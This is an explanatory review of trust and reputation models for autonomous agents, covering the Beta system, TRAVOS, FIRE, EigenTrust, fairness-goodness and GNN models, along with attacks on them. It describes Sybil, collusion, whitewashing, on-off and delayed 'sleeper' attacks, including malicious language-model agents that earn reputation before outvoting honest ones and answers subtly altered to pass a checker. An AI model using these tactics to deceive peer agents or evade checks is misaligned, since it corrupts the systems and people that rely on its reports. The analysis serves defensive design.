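# Learned trust scores for autonomous agents and how they fail under adversarial manipulation

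## What a trust score is and how it can be attacked

A trust score is a number that estimates how likely an agent is to behave as expected. Software agents, sensors, robots and vehicles use these scores when they have to rely on one another and cannot check in advance what the others will do. The score summarizes how the agent behaved in earlier dealings and what others reported about it. Research on trust scores developed around online markets and peer-to-peer file sharing, and it now extends to teams of AI agents built on large language models.

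Suppose an agent has to buy a translation for its user and can choose between two providers. It has used provider A three times, with two good results, and has never used provider B. It can also read other agents' ratings, which are good in 30 out of 40 cases for A and 18 out of 20 for B. It knows nothing else about either provider.

The agent that has to decide is the trustor, and A and B are trustees. A third agent that reports on a trustee is a rater (older papers also write "witness" or "advisor"). The trustor's own three dealings with A are direct evidence, and the ratings are indirect evidence. An agent's role can change from one dealing to the next.

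### From evidence to a decision

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems*, divide trusting into two steps, evaluating candidates and then choosing among them. Collecting evidence comes before both steps, and updating the record comes after them.

Most models compute the score as a weighted average, with a weight γ between 0 and 1 on the direct evidence and 1 − γ on the indirect evidence. Many papers set γ to 0.5. Provider A's score is then 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.71. For provider B the trustor has no experience of its own, so γ has to be 0 and the score is 0.90.

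Other models let γ grow with experience. One that Yu and colleagues describe sets γ to N/N<sub>min</sub>, where N is the number of the trustor's own dealings, until N reaches N<sub>min</sub> = −(1/2ε²) ln((1 − ϑ)/2). Here ε is the error the trustor will tolerate and ϑ is the confidence it requires. For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, N<sub>min</sub> is 185. After three dealings with A, the trustor would put less than 2% of the weight on its own experience. A newcomer to a market therefore relies almost entirely on strangers' reports, whichever rule it uses.

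A single number also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Two successes in two dealings are a perfect record but little evidence, so some models attach a separate measure of certainty. Context matters too, since a good record in repairing computers is weak evidence about selling T-shirts.

In most models the trustor chooses greedily, picking the candidate with the highest score, which is B in the example. A manipulator can therefore win the whole job by raising a candidate's score just above its rival's.

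After an interaction, the trustor records the outcome and may share it as a rating. Many models also multiply old evidence by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 at each step. With a factor of 0.9, an interaction from ten steps ago counts about a third as much as a new one. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) describes how a system that heavily penalizes inconsistent behavior resists agents that alternate between good and bad behavior, but also shuts out newcomers and agents that had bad luck, such as a faulty network connection.

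### Three ways to compute the score

A statistical trust model applies a formula with stated assumptions. The best-known example, the Beta Reputation System of 2002, counts good and bad outcomes and uses the counts to calculate the probability that the next outcome will be good.

Graph-based methods compute trust scores by applying a fixed rule to the whole network of who trusts whom, so that a rating from a well-trusted agent counts more than one from an unknown agent. The standard example is EigenTrust, a method for file-sharing networks, which arranges the trust values in a matrix and takes the scores from the matrix's left eigenvector.

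A learned trust model gets its parameters from data or experience. Much recent work trains graph neural networks (GNNs) on past ratings to predict who will trust whom. A GNN represents each node of a network by combining information from its neighbours. *TrustGuard* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which presents one such model, makes the usual argument for learning. Simple statistical formulas are sensitive to their weights, and models that reason by preset rules depend on prior knowledge of the application. A learned model can find weights and rules by itself if it has enough data, but an attacker may have supplied some of that data.

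### Where agents use trust scores

Wireless sensor networks and the Internet of Things were early applications of trust scores because an attacker can physically capture a cheap device and keep it in the network as an insider. *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006) used trust evaluation to choose safer routes through networks without fixed infrastructure. Vehicles face a similar problem when an unknown car warns them of ice or an accident, and so do robots that plan around the positions their teammates report.

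Most of the real data comes from marketplaces. On Bitcoin-OTC, where people trade bitcoin anonymously, users rate one another to lower the risk of fraud. The public record from 2010 to 2016 covers 5,881 users, with 32,029 ratings of trust and 3,563 of distrust. It has become a standard test set for learned models.

Teams of language-model agents are the newest setting for trust scores. *ERC-8004*, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives agents public registries for identity, reputation and validation. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes scoring such agents on completion rate, timeliness, the resources they contribute and the consistency of the records they submit, with feedback from other agents after each task. In *MiniRep* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues study agents that answer the same question, debate it and then vote with weights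 that depend on reputation. Older weaknesses remain. Star ratings and call counts are easy to game, as *TrustFlow* (2026) points out for marketplaces that may hold millions of agents. According to *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026), attack-resistant reputation is still an open problem in systems already in use.

### Attacks through the ratings

The vocabulary for attacks on trust scores comes largely from research on online commerce. In *Mechanisms for Coping with Unfair Ratings and Discriminatory Behavior*, Dellarocas (2000) considered buyers who conspire to rate sellers unfairly and sellers who serve some buyers worse than others. Later authors also credit his work with the distinction between "ballot stuffing" and "bad-mouthing". Hoffman and colleagues then classified attacks by their effect on a reputation, and researchers on language-model agents still build on those classes.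 Hoffman and colleagues assume that attackers are legitimate members of the system, so checking credentials does not stop them.

Bad-mouthing, which Hoffman and colleagues call slandering, means giving false negative ratings to a good agent. If a competitor adds 20 false bad ratings to provider A, A's record becomes 30 good ratings out of 60 and its score falls from 0.71 to 0.58. Ballot stuffing, or good-mouthing, means giving false positive ratings to a bad agent. Suppose 15 of B's 18 good ratings came from accounts that B's operator controls. Without those ratings, B has three good results out of five, or 0.60, so A was the better choice.

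A designer can prevent bad-mouthing by recording only positive events, but honest agents then have no way to warn others about a cheat. False ratings are not rare. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 16% of restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp are dishonest.

One false rating seldom moves a trust score far, so attackers tend to collude, meaning that several agents coordinate their ratings or conduct to move scores. Colluding agents can rate each other after real but pointless transactions, which defeats a system that requires only proof that a transaction took place.

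The group may be a single attacker controlling many identities, called Sybil identities. Yu and colleagues find that many trust models assume most raters are reliable, which makes these models vulnerable to this attack. A common filter throws out ratings that stray far from the majority view. An attacker who can create accounts for free can become the majority, and the filter will then throw out the honest ratings. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (Zhang, 2012) uses "Sybil attack" only when dishonest raters outnumber honest ones, while most other authors use it for any attacker with multiple identities.

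Some models score raters for honesty and discount ratings from unreliable ones. Zhang describes a "camouflage" attack on such models, in which raters give fair ratings until they have earned credibility and then start to lie.

### Attacks through conduct

A trustee can exploit its score without a single false rating. The simplest way is whitewashing, in which it cheats, abandons its ruined identity and returns under a new one. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose good reputation attracts business, and which can either keep earning from that reputation or cheat once and start again from a worse position. Cheating pays when the immediate gain exceeds the sum of the lost future income, the cost of getting back into business and any financial penalty. A company that cheats may face lawsuits and exclusion as well as bad reviews, but a software agent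 on an open blockchain, with no identifiable owner, may face only the cost of rebuilding its record.

In this model, a high score gives an agent reason both to behave honestly and to cheat, because the agent with the best reputation has the most to lose and also handles the most business it could steal. Raters can whitewash too. In the whitewashing attack that Zhang tests, dishonest raters open new accounts to recover a neutral standing.

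In an on-off attack, the trustee alternates good and bad conduct so that its score stays high enough for it to keep exploiting others. *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* considers a captured sensor node that misbehaves now and then and stays trusted. Under simple averaging, a trustee that cheats in one dealing out of four has a long-run score of 0.75, so a trustor that accepts anything above 0.7 will accept it indefinitely. Hoffman and colleagues describe a group version, the oscillation attack, in which one team behaves well and props up the scores of another team that cheats. The teams swap roles once the cheating team's scores are too low to be useful.

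In a delayed attack, the trustee behaves well for a long time and then switches once to behaving badly, which is why some papers call it a sleeper or a traitor. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which ten language-model agents debate the location of a circle's centre. Seven give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records give (3, 1). If votes count in proportion to past reputation and the three together have more weight than the seven, the group returns the wrong answer.

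Delayed attacks take several forms in commerce. A seller can be honest in small sales and cheat in a large one, or cheat freely just before leaving the market, when it no longer needs its reputation. It can also exploit the delay between payment and delivery to cheat many buyers before the first complaint arrives.

Many papers on GNNs use the name "on-off attack" for something else. In the TrustGuard experiments, Wang and colleagues had the attackers bad-mouth their targets in one time slot and behave honestly in the next. Usman and Lee (2025) tested *DGTEN*, another GNN, in much the same way. Their attackers gave false distrust ratings to 10% of the well-regarded nodes in one snapshot of the network and added none in the next. In these tests the raters alternate, while the trustees they target may be honest throughout.

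When a trustee alternates between good and bad conduct, every rating it receives can be true, so a filter that looks for lying raters has nothing to find. If raters instead switch their bad-mouthing on and off, some ratings are false, and a filter has some chance of catching them. Robustness to alternating bad-mouthing therefore does not show that a model can handle a trustee that cheats every fourth time. Zhang and colleagues use "on-off" for a different behavior, a delayed attack in which agents build a reputation and then attack on every later task.

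### Poisoning, evasion and adaptive attackers

Security researchers also classify attacks by the stage they target. Poisoning corrupts the evidence or the training data. Evasion changes neither, but gives a trained model an input that it will misjudge.

False ratings corrupt all three kinds of trust model in different ways. In a statistical model, a false rating enters one trustee's count and changes that trustee's score. In a graph-based model, the effect can spread through the network to other agents. In a learned model, false ratings can shift the parameters and so worsen predictions even about trustees who received no false ratings.

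Whether evasion is possible depends on the model's input when it makes its judgement. *CAT* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a later GNN from the same group as TrustGuard, takes only a pair of nodes, trustor and trustee, as input at that stage. The paper rules out evasion because the attacker has nothing to disguise. A system that inspects the content of an agent's work is more exposed. Zhang and colleagues use a small language model to judge whether each answer is correct, and one of their attacks changes a single arithmetic operation in an otherwise honest solution. The checker may accept such an answer even though its result is wrong.

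Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A fixed attack stays the same whatever the defence. In TrustGuard's bad-mouthing tests, for instance, the experimenters picked 10% of the good nodes in the test set at random and gave each as many false ratings as it had existing connections. An adaptive attacker knows or learns the defence and adjusts to it. TrustGuard gives little weight to ratings between dissimilar nodes, but Usman and Lee argue that an attacker can get around a fixed similarity threshold by making false links look like links between similar nodes.

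An attacker may also have partial knowledge of the system. The stronger attacker in the CAT study sees the whole network and its history and can build a substitute model to plan its moves, but it does not know the real model's design and cannot query it. The study adds an adaptive attack that mixes up a user's dealings across product categories, because CAT relies on those categories to distinguish contexts. *MiniRep* uses "adaptive" more narrowly, for an attack in which malicious agents build a reputation and then only some of them attack at a time.

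Experimenters report the damage either as an attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the attacker gets the result it wants, or as a fall in the model's overall accuracy. These measures can differ widely. If an attacker tries to reverse the scores of ten trustees in a market of a thousand and succeeds with all ten, its success rate is 100%, but accuracy across the market falls by at most one percentage point.

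## The case for statistical models with stated assumptions

Designers of statistical trust models argue that a trust score should come from a formula whose assumptions anyone can read. When the formula gives a wrong score, an engineer can trace the error to a particular assumption. The formula also shows how uncertain each score is, and it gives a usable score after a handful of interactions, whereas a learned model usually trains on thousands of past ratings.

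### The Beta score

The Beta formula, from *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002), assumes that the trustee has a fixed but unknown probability p of behaving well in each dealing. Before it has any evidence, the trustor treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For any given p, the probability of observing r good outcomes and s bad ones is proportional to p<sup>r</sup>(1 − p)<sup>s</sup>, so by Bayes' rule the trustor's belief about p after observing them has the same shape. This is a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1.

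The trust score is the mean of the curve, which is the integral of p × p<sup>r</sup>(1 − p)<sup>s</sup> from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of p<sup>r</sup>(1 − p)<sup>s</sup>. The integral of p<sup>a</sup>(1 − p)<sup>b</sup> is a!b!/(a + b + 1)!, so nearly everything cancels:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

In effect, the trustor starts with one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one. A trustee with no record scores 0.5. Two successes in two dealings raise the score to 0.75, and 200 in 200 raise it to 0.995.

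The trustor combines reports by adding up everyone's good and bad outcomes and applying the formula to the totals. This makes the effect of fake ratings easy to calculate. Suppose a trustee has 2 good outcomes and 8 bad ones, so its score is 3/12, or 0.25. If its operator adds 20 fake positive ratings, the score rises to 23/32, or 0.72. If the trustor gives those ratings one tenth of the normal weight, they add only 2 good outcomes and the score is 5/14, or 0.36.

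Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, build on the same distribution and add a measure of confidence. It is the share of the Beta curve that lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, the example looks like this:

| Evidence | Good | Bad | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True record | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 58% |
| With 20 false positive ratings | 22 | 8 | 0.72 | 80% |
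| With the false ratings at one tenth | 4 | 8 | 0.36 | 56% |

The false ratings raise the score and make the trustor more confident in it. Under TRAVOS, however, a trustor consults raters only when its confidence from its own dealings with the trustee is below a threshold, so false ratings have no effect on a trustor whose own experience is sufficient.

Jøsang and Ismail also let a rating count for more when the transaction was expensive, so a seller gains little reputation from trivial sales.

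### Discounting unreliable raters

The example sets the weight at one tenth without explaining why. Jøsang and Ismail derive the weight from the rater's own reputation. Under their formula, a good rating from a rater with no bad outcomes counts almost in full if the rater has 1,000 good outcomes, as half a rating if it has three, and as nothing if it has none. But a reputation for delivering goods on time is weak evidence of honesty as a rater, and a seller that trades honestly can use its standing to promote a partner that cheats.

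Teacy and colleagues instead judge each rater by how well its earlier reports matched what the trustor later experienced. Suppose a rater reports 20 good dealings with a trustee and no bad ones. The trustor then takes these steps:

1. Turn the report into a score, here 21/22 or 0.95. TRAVOS divides the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bins, and this report falls in the top bin, from 0.8 to 1.
2. Find the earlier occasions when the same rater gave a report in that bin, about any trustee, and the trustor then dealt with that trustee itself. Count how many of those dealings went well and how many went badly.
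3. Form a Beta distribution from the two counts. The share of it that lies inside the bin is the rater's estimated accuracy, ρ. If 90% of the dealings went well, ρ approaches 1 as evidence accumulates, and if most went badly it approaches 0.
4. Pull the report towards a state of no information. The new mean is 0.5 + ρ(0.95 − 0.5), and the standard deviation moves towards that of a flat distribution in the same proportion.
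5. Convert the adjusted mean and standard deviation back into numbers of good and bad outcomes, and add these to the totals.

For an unknown rater, the distribution in step 3 is flat and a fifth of it lies in each bin, so ρ is 0.2. The report of 20 good dealings then counts as about 0.9 good outcomes and 0.3 bad ones. Added to the record of 2 good and 8 bad, it moves the score from 0.25 to 0.29 instead of 0.72.

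The standard deviation has to change because a rater can claim any number of dealings. Teacy and colleagues start from a record of about 800 outcomes with a mean of 0.66. Adding a report of 400 outcomes that average 0.5 lowers the mean to 0.61, while a report of 10,000 outcomes with the same average lowers it to 0.51. Unless ρ is very close to 1, step 4 shrinks a huge claim far more than a modest one.

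TRAVOS was tested in a simulated market of 101 providers whose true reliability ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The trustor had never dealt with any of them and relied on 20 raters. In different runs none, half or all of the raters lied by inverting each score. TRAVOS was compared with a version of the Beta system that ignores ratings far from the average. When some raters lied, TRAVOS's error was never larger than the Beta system's, and it fell as the trustor gained experience of the raters, while the Beta system's error stayed the same. When all 20 lied, both models did worse than a trustor that gave every provider 0.5, though TRAVOS's error was smaller than the Beta system's.

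During this learning, listening to raters can temporarily make the trustor less accurate than relying on its own dealings alone. This happened in runs where half the raters lied and the trustor had only ten past interactions with each rater, but not when it had 20.

In *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, Yu and Singh adapt a simpler rule from the weighted majority algorithm, a method for combining the advice of several experts. Each rater divides its report into belief that the trustee is trustworthy, belief that it is not, and uncertainty. Every rater starts with a weight of 1. The trustor multiplies both beliefs by the rater's weight, adds the remainder to uncertainty, and merges the reports. After dealing with the trustee directly, the trustor multiplies each rater's weight by 1 − d/2, where d is the gap between that rater's forecast and the result. A rater that forecasts 0.1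 when the result is 0.9 loses 40% of its weight, and three such forecasts leave it with less than a quarter of its starting weight.

Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents, of which 10 reported the opposite of the truth, 10 exaggerated upwards and 10 downwards. The average prediction error fell from 0.31 to about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds, and to less than 0.05 after 8,000. The average weight of the agents that reversed the truth fell from 1 to about 0.2 within 5,000 rounds. Small exaggerations lower a rater's weight much less, since a forecast that is off by 0.1 reduces it by only 5%.

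### Combining several kinds of evidence

In an open system, a trustor often has no past dealings with a trustee and cannot find a rater. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) therefore presents FIRE, a model that combines four sources: the trustor's own dealings, reports from raters, signed references that the trustee provides from past partners, and rules about roles. The trustor's owner writes these rules, such as one to expect honesty from agents with the same owner.

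For each source, FIRE averages ratings between −1 and +1, giving recent ones more weight. It also computes a reliability between 0 and 1, which rises with the amount of evidence and falls when the ratings disagree. With the default settings, one fresh rating gives a reliability of 0.5, and three fresh ones that agree give 0.875. The overall score is the average of the source scores, each weighted by its reliability times a fixed coefficient. The coefficient is 2 for the trustor's own dealings and for role rules, 1 for raters, and 0.5 for references, which get the least weight because a trustee will present only its best ones.

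An explicit formula lets a designer calculate the worst case in advance. Suppose the trustor has had one terrible dealing with a trustee, rated −1, and no role rule applies. The trustor's own evidence has a weight of 2 × 0.5, or 1. The trustee's references have a combined weight of at most 0.5, however many it presents, so even perfect references cannot raise the score above −0.33. An attacker that also controls all the raters can increase the weight of the favorable evidence to 1.5 and raise the score to 0.2. After three terrible dealings in quick succession, the trustor's own evidence has a weight of about 1.75, and no number of false ratings can make the score positive.

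FIRE also needs few ratings. Huynh and colleagues simulated 100 service providers, about half of them worth using, and scored each dealing's benefit to the trustor from −10 to 10. In their fifth dealing, trustors with FIRE gained an average of 5.06, against 3.53 for trustors with Sporas, a central system that collects everyone's ratings. After ten rounds, FIRE was using an average of 3.3 ratings per judgement and Sporas 15.6. References made the largest difference early on. In the tenth dealing, trustors that could read references gained 5.9, and those with only their own experience and raters' reports gained 2.6. Every agent in these simulations told the truth, so the simulations did not test FIRE's resistance to lies.

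In *REGRET*, Sabater and Sierra describe a system of the same name that takes account of the groups agents belong to. The trustor combines its own experience of the trustee, its experience of other members of the trustee's group, and what the trustor's own group knows about the trustee and those other members. A newcomer from a respected firm therefore starts with a good reputation. Regret also builds a reputation from several weighted aspects, so that in one example a seller's reputation is 60% product quality, 20% price and 20% delivery date. Huynh and colleagues object that most of Regret depends on a map of the social relations between agents, and that its designers do not explain how an agent would build one.

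Designers of explicit formulas also disagree with each other. Teacy and colleagues regard trust formulas from outside probability theory as somewhat ad hoc, because their inventors shaped them to give the desired results. FIRE's coefficients are open to this criticism, since Huynh and colleagues chose them by judgement. Huynh and colleagues object in turn that TRAVOS is too crude for many applications because it records every dealing as either a success or a failure. The TrustGuard researchers complain that statistical formulas are sensitive to their weights. This applies more to FIRE than to the basic Beta score, which has no weights to choose until the trustor starts discounting raters.

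### What each assumption offers an attacker

The Beta formula assumes that a trustee's conduct is stable. It treats p, the probability of a good outcome, as fixed, so the order of outcomes doesn't affect the score. A trustee with 90 good outcomes followed by 10 bad ones scores 0.89, the same as one whose 10 failures came at random. On-off and delayed attacks exploit this. TRAVOS makes the same assumption, which Teacy and colleagues call unsafe in many cases.

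Defenders reply that a trustor can give old evidence less weight. Sabater and Sierra simulated a seller that earned 2,400 points out of 3,000 over 66 reliable dealings, then dropped to a standard worth 720. Regret, using only the latest 20 ratings, adjusted quickly, while the plain average that Amazon's auction site used did not. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) explains that other models let p drift over time, so the estimate can follow a trustee whose conduct changes. FIRE also remained useful when simulated providers changed at random. A strategic trustee is harder to handle because it can time its conduct to the formula. Later researchers found that a "con-man", which cheats and then behaves well until its score recovers, can exploit Regret, FIRE, and Yu and Singh's model.

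TRAVOS also assumes that a trustee treats all its partners alike. If a seller serves everyone well except one trustor, that trustor will mistake honest raters for liars and discount their praise of other sellers too.

To judge a rater, the trustor must have received several of its reports and then dealt with the same trustees. Liu points out that TRAVOS depends on extensive history of this kind. Few pairs of agents in a large market have it, so the weight given to unknown raters matters a great deal. Jøsang and Ismail's discounting ignores unknown raters, including honest newcomers. Yu and Singh give them full weight, which rewards raters for whitewashing.

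An attacker can get around TRAVOS's cautious start by spreading false ratings across many new accounts. If the 20 false ratings in the worked example come from 20 new accounts with one rating each, TRAVOS's formulas give a score of 0.41, compared with 0.29 when a single new account reports all 20 dealings. With 200 such accounts the score reaches 0.71, about the same as 20 false ratings produce without discounting.

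A patient attacker can instead build up a good history first, as in the camouflage attack. Suppose a rater gives 50 glowing reports, each followed by a good interaction, and then five false ones, each followed by a bad interaction. Its estimated accuracy is still 0.98, because TRAVOS does not discount old reports. Liu finds a remedy in a later design, the Personalized Trust Model, which applies a forgetting factor to raters' reports as well.

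A rater can exploit the bins by lying selectively. Suppose it truthfully praises nine trustees that succeed 90% of the time and falsely praises a tenth that succeeds 10% of the time. If the trustor deals with all ten equally often, 82% of the dealings go well. That rate is still in the top bin, so the rater's estimated accuracy approaches 1 and it can keep lying about the tenth trustee. Narrower bins would catch the lie, but the trustor would need more shared history to fill them.

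Adding up outcomes is correct only if the reports are independent, meaning that each describes separate events. Jøsang and Ismail state this condition and describe a fraud that violated it. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by rating each other and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

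Yu and Singh let raters pass on only what they have observed themselves, so that one observation repeated by several honest agents isn't counted as several. Colluding raters can still invent observations. The signatures on FIRE's references prove who wrote them, but a rater colluding with the trustee can sign a false one.

Defenders reply that a trustor should judge raters one at a time. Teacy and colleagues point out that TRAVOS discards the reports of persistent liars whatever share of the raters they make up, whereas filters that compare ratings with one another, including later ones that use clustering, generally need an honest majority. Judging raters individually works only for those the trustor has had time to test. Limiting the total weight of all raters, as FIRE does, also protects against raters it has never met, but it limits honest warnings too. Under such a limit, reports from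 a thousand cheated buyers have almost the same total weight as reports from ten.

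## The case for computing trust from the graph of who trusts whom

A trustor that judges raters one at a time can judge only the few it has dealt with. Graph-based methods also use the ratings that everyone else has given. If agent i has had good dealings with j, and j has had good dealings with k, then i has some reason to trust k even if i and k have never met. Following such chains through the whole network produces a score for most trustees. These methods need no training data, and anyone who holds the ratings can recompute the scores. Some of them also have proven limits on how far a manipulator can raise its own score, whatever ratings it invents.

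The argument assumes, as Jøsang and Ismail's discounting does, that agents that provide good service also tend to rate others honestly. The methods differ mainly in how much damage a dishonest but trusted agent can do.

### How EigenTrust computes a score

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, set out to reduce the number of fake files in file-sharing networks, whose members ("peers") download from strangers. Each peer i subtracts its bad downloads from peer j from its good ones, which gives s<sub>ij</sub>. It then replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total:

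c<sub>ij</sub> = max(s<sub>ij</sub>, 0) / Σ<sub>j</sub> max(s<sub>ij</sub>, 0)

Suppose a peer has had 8 good and 2 bad downloads from one source, 3 good and 1 bad from a second, and 1 good and 4 bad from a third. Good minus bad downloads gives 6, 2 and −3, so the peer gives the three sources 0.75, 0.25 and 0 of its trust. Each peer's values add up to 1, so a peer that reports a million invented downloads has no more trust to hand out than before. However, the third source, which cheated, gets the same zero as a stranger.

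Peer i then asks the peers it trusts for their opinions and weights each answer by that trust, so its trust in peer k becomes Σ<sub>j</sub> c<sub>ij</sub>c<sub>jk</sub>. If C is the matrix of all the c values and C′ is its transpose, this step multiplies peer i's list of trust values by C′. Asking the peers that those peers trust multiplies the list by C′ again. In a well-connected network, the list stops changing after enough rounds and is the same whichever peer starts. This final list t satisfies t = C′t, so it is the left principal eigenvector of C.

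Another way to understand t is to imagine an agent that wanders through the network, moving from peer i to peer j with probability c<sub>ij</sub>. A peer's score is the share of time the agent spends there.

A colluding group can trap the wanderer. If the members give all their trust to one another, the wanderer never leaves once it has entered, and the group ends up with all the trust. Kamvar and colleagues therefore add a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers:

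t = (1 − a)C′t + ap

The vector p divides a weight of 1 equally among the pre-trusted peers and gives everyone else zero. At each step, the wanderer jumps to a pre-trusted peer with probability a and otherwise follows the ratings. A peer that trusts nobody is assigned p as its trust values. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

### What a colluding group can gain

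Suppose a colluding group passes no trust to outsiders and receives 5% of the trust that honest peers give out. None of the pre-trusted peers belongs to it. Let x be the group's share of all trust. In each round the group keeps its own x and receives 5% of the honest peers' 1 − x, and the factor 1 − a shrinks both amounts:

x = (1 − a)(x + 0.05(1 − x))

Solving for x gives

x = 0.05(1 − a) / (a + 0.05(1 − a))

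With a = 0.15 the group ends with 22% of all trust, and with a = 0.5 about 5%. The table compares this group with one that receives the same 5% but passes all its trust on to honest peers. The last column shows the share of the network's trust that has travelled at least four links from a pre-trusted peer, (1 − a)<sup>4</sup>.

| a | Group that hoards its trust | Group that passes it on | Trust that travelled four or more links |
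|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.8% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 22% | 4.1% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 6% |

At a = 0.15, hoarding multiplies the group's share by more than five. Raising a to 0.5 removes most of that gain, but it also discards most of the evidence from the wider network, which was the reason for using a graph. An honest peer whose customers are all far from the pre-trusted peers then has a score near zero. The pre-trusted peers hold at least half of all trust, so if peers choose sources in proportion to trust, the pre-trusted peers will get much of the work.

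A high a also makes the choice of pre-trusted peers critical. If one of three pre-trusted peers secretly belongs to the group, the group gets 48% of all trust at a = 0.15 and still gets 37% at a = 0.5. Kamvar and colleagues therefore recommend choosing very few pre-trusted peers, but leave open how to choose them.

### Simulated attacks on EigenTrust

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added attackers that always supplied fake files. Good peers also supplied fakes by mistake 5% of the time. When attackers made up 40% of the network and colluded, about 87% of downloads were fake if peers chose their sources at random. With EigenTrust the figure was about 10%, nearly the same as when the attackers did not collude. These attackers received almost no trust from honest peers, so they had little trust to keep within their group.

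Attackers did better when they earned some trust first. In a network with 53 good peers and 20 attackers, fake files peaked at 28% of downloads when the attackers supplied genuine files half the time. Attackers could also divide the labor, with some acting as "spies" that supplied only genuine files and gave all their trust to partners that supplied only fakes. With spies, attackers needed about 400 genuine uploads to achieve 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 without spies.

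EigenTrust has no good defense against a peer that cheats rarely. A peer that sends a virus in one download out of 100 earns 98 points of local trust, while a perfect peer earns 100, and Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address this attack. Subtracting bad downloads from good ones also favors peers that provide more downloads. A peer that cheats in one download out of four earns as much from 200 downloads as an honest peer earns from 100.

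Attackers can also target the calculation itself. In a network without a central server, several other peers compute each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. A colluding group with more than 40% of the network could therefore influence the results. The simulations included networks where 70% of the peers were attackers, but assumed that the scores were computed correctly.

### Using distrust as well as trust

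EigenTrust ignores how strongly a peer distrusts another, since every negative value becomes zero. In 2016 Kumar, Spezzano and colleagues published the fairness-goodness algorithm, which uses negative ratings too. It gives each agent two scores. Goodness measures how well others should rate the agent, and fairness measures how accurately the agent rates others. Each score depends on the other:

g(v) = average over v's raters u of f(u) × W(u, v)

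f(u) = 1 − average over u's trustees v of |W(u, v) − g(v)| / R

W(u, v) is the rating that u gave v, on a scale from −1 to 1, and R is the width of the scale, which is 2. The algorithm starts with every score at 1 and repeats the two formulas until the scores settle. It can then predict how u would rate an agent u has never met by multiplying u's fairness by that agent's goodness.

Suppose four raters each rate two trustees, X and Y. Three truthfully give X a rating of 1 and Y a rating of −1, and the fourth gives the opposite ratings. The scores settle at a goodness of 0.5 for X and −0.5 for Y, and a fairness of 0.75 for each truthful rater and 0.25 for the liar. X's goodness equals the plain average of its ratings because the formula divides by the number of raters, not by their total fairness. Fairness makes more difference to a newcomer with a single rating. The newcomer's goodness settles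 at 0.81 if a truthful rater gives it a 1, and at 0.43 if the liar does.

Patel, Sahni and Mujumdar (2021), in *Trust as a Metric for Resiliency in Signed Social Networks*, used the algorithm to predict later ratings on Bitcoin-OTC from earlier ones. Its average error was about 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1. They call this low but did not compare it with a simple guess such as the average rating, and most ratings in that market are positive.

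The algorithm has no outside standard of fairness, so a coordinated majority of liars can pass as fair. If three of the four raters in the example lie, the truthful one ends with a fairness of 0.25.

### Why a symmetric score cannot resist Sybil identities

The fairness-goodness algorithm gives no agent a special position, so if agents swap names, their scores swap with them and nothing else changes. A reputation function with this property is called symmetric. EigenTrust without its pre-trusted peers is also symmetric, as is PageRank, which ranks web pages using a random walk that restarts at any page with equal probability.

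Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. In the proof, an attacker copies the whole network, creating a Sybil for every real agent and a matching rating between Sybils for every real rating. The copy has the same structure as the original, so a symmetric function cannot distinguish them. The Sybil that copies the best agent therefore gets the same score as that agent, although no honest agent has ever dealt with the copy.

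Copying a large network takes many accounts, but attackers don't always need so many. The lecture course *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function can guarantee every agent's rank even if the attacker can add only one identity.

An asymmetric function avoids the problem by computing trust from a particular starting point, such as the trustor or a list of pre-trusted agents. No links lead from the starting point to the copied network, so its members get no trust. Asymmetry alone does not make a function safe, though. EigenTrust with pre-trusted peers is asymmetric, but the colluding group still turned 5% of honest peers' trust into 22% of the total.

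Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, trace this weakness to the way PageRank counts return visits. An agent can create one Sybil and exchange links with it, so that the random walk moves back and forth between the two. This often raises the agent's score three- to fourfold.

Hopcroft and Sheldon instead score an agent by the probability that the wanderer reaches it before next jumping back to a starting point. An agent's own links affect only what happens after the wanderer arrives, so they cannot change its score. In the worked example with a = 0.15, the chance of reaching the colluding group is 22% whether the group hoards its trust or passes it on. An agent can still lower a rival's score by removing its own links that lead to the rival, but Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that an agent that changes only its own links can never overtake a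 rival with at least twice its score.

How well the scores resist Sybils depends on where the random walk starts. If it starts only at trusted agents, Sybils cannot help the attacker. If it can start at any account, an attacker with enough Sybils can raise its own score to almost 0.85 and drive the honest agents' scores towards zero. Cheng and Friedman's standard requires that no agent be able to improve its rank at all. Hopcroft and Sheldon consider this standard very strong and offer a limit on the damage instead.

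### Trust as a maximum flow

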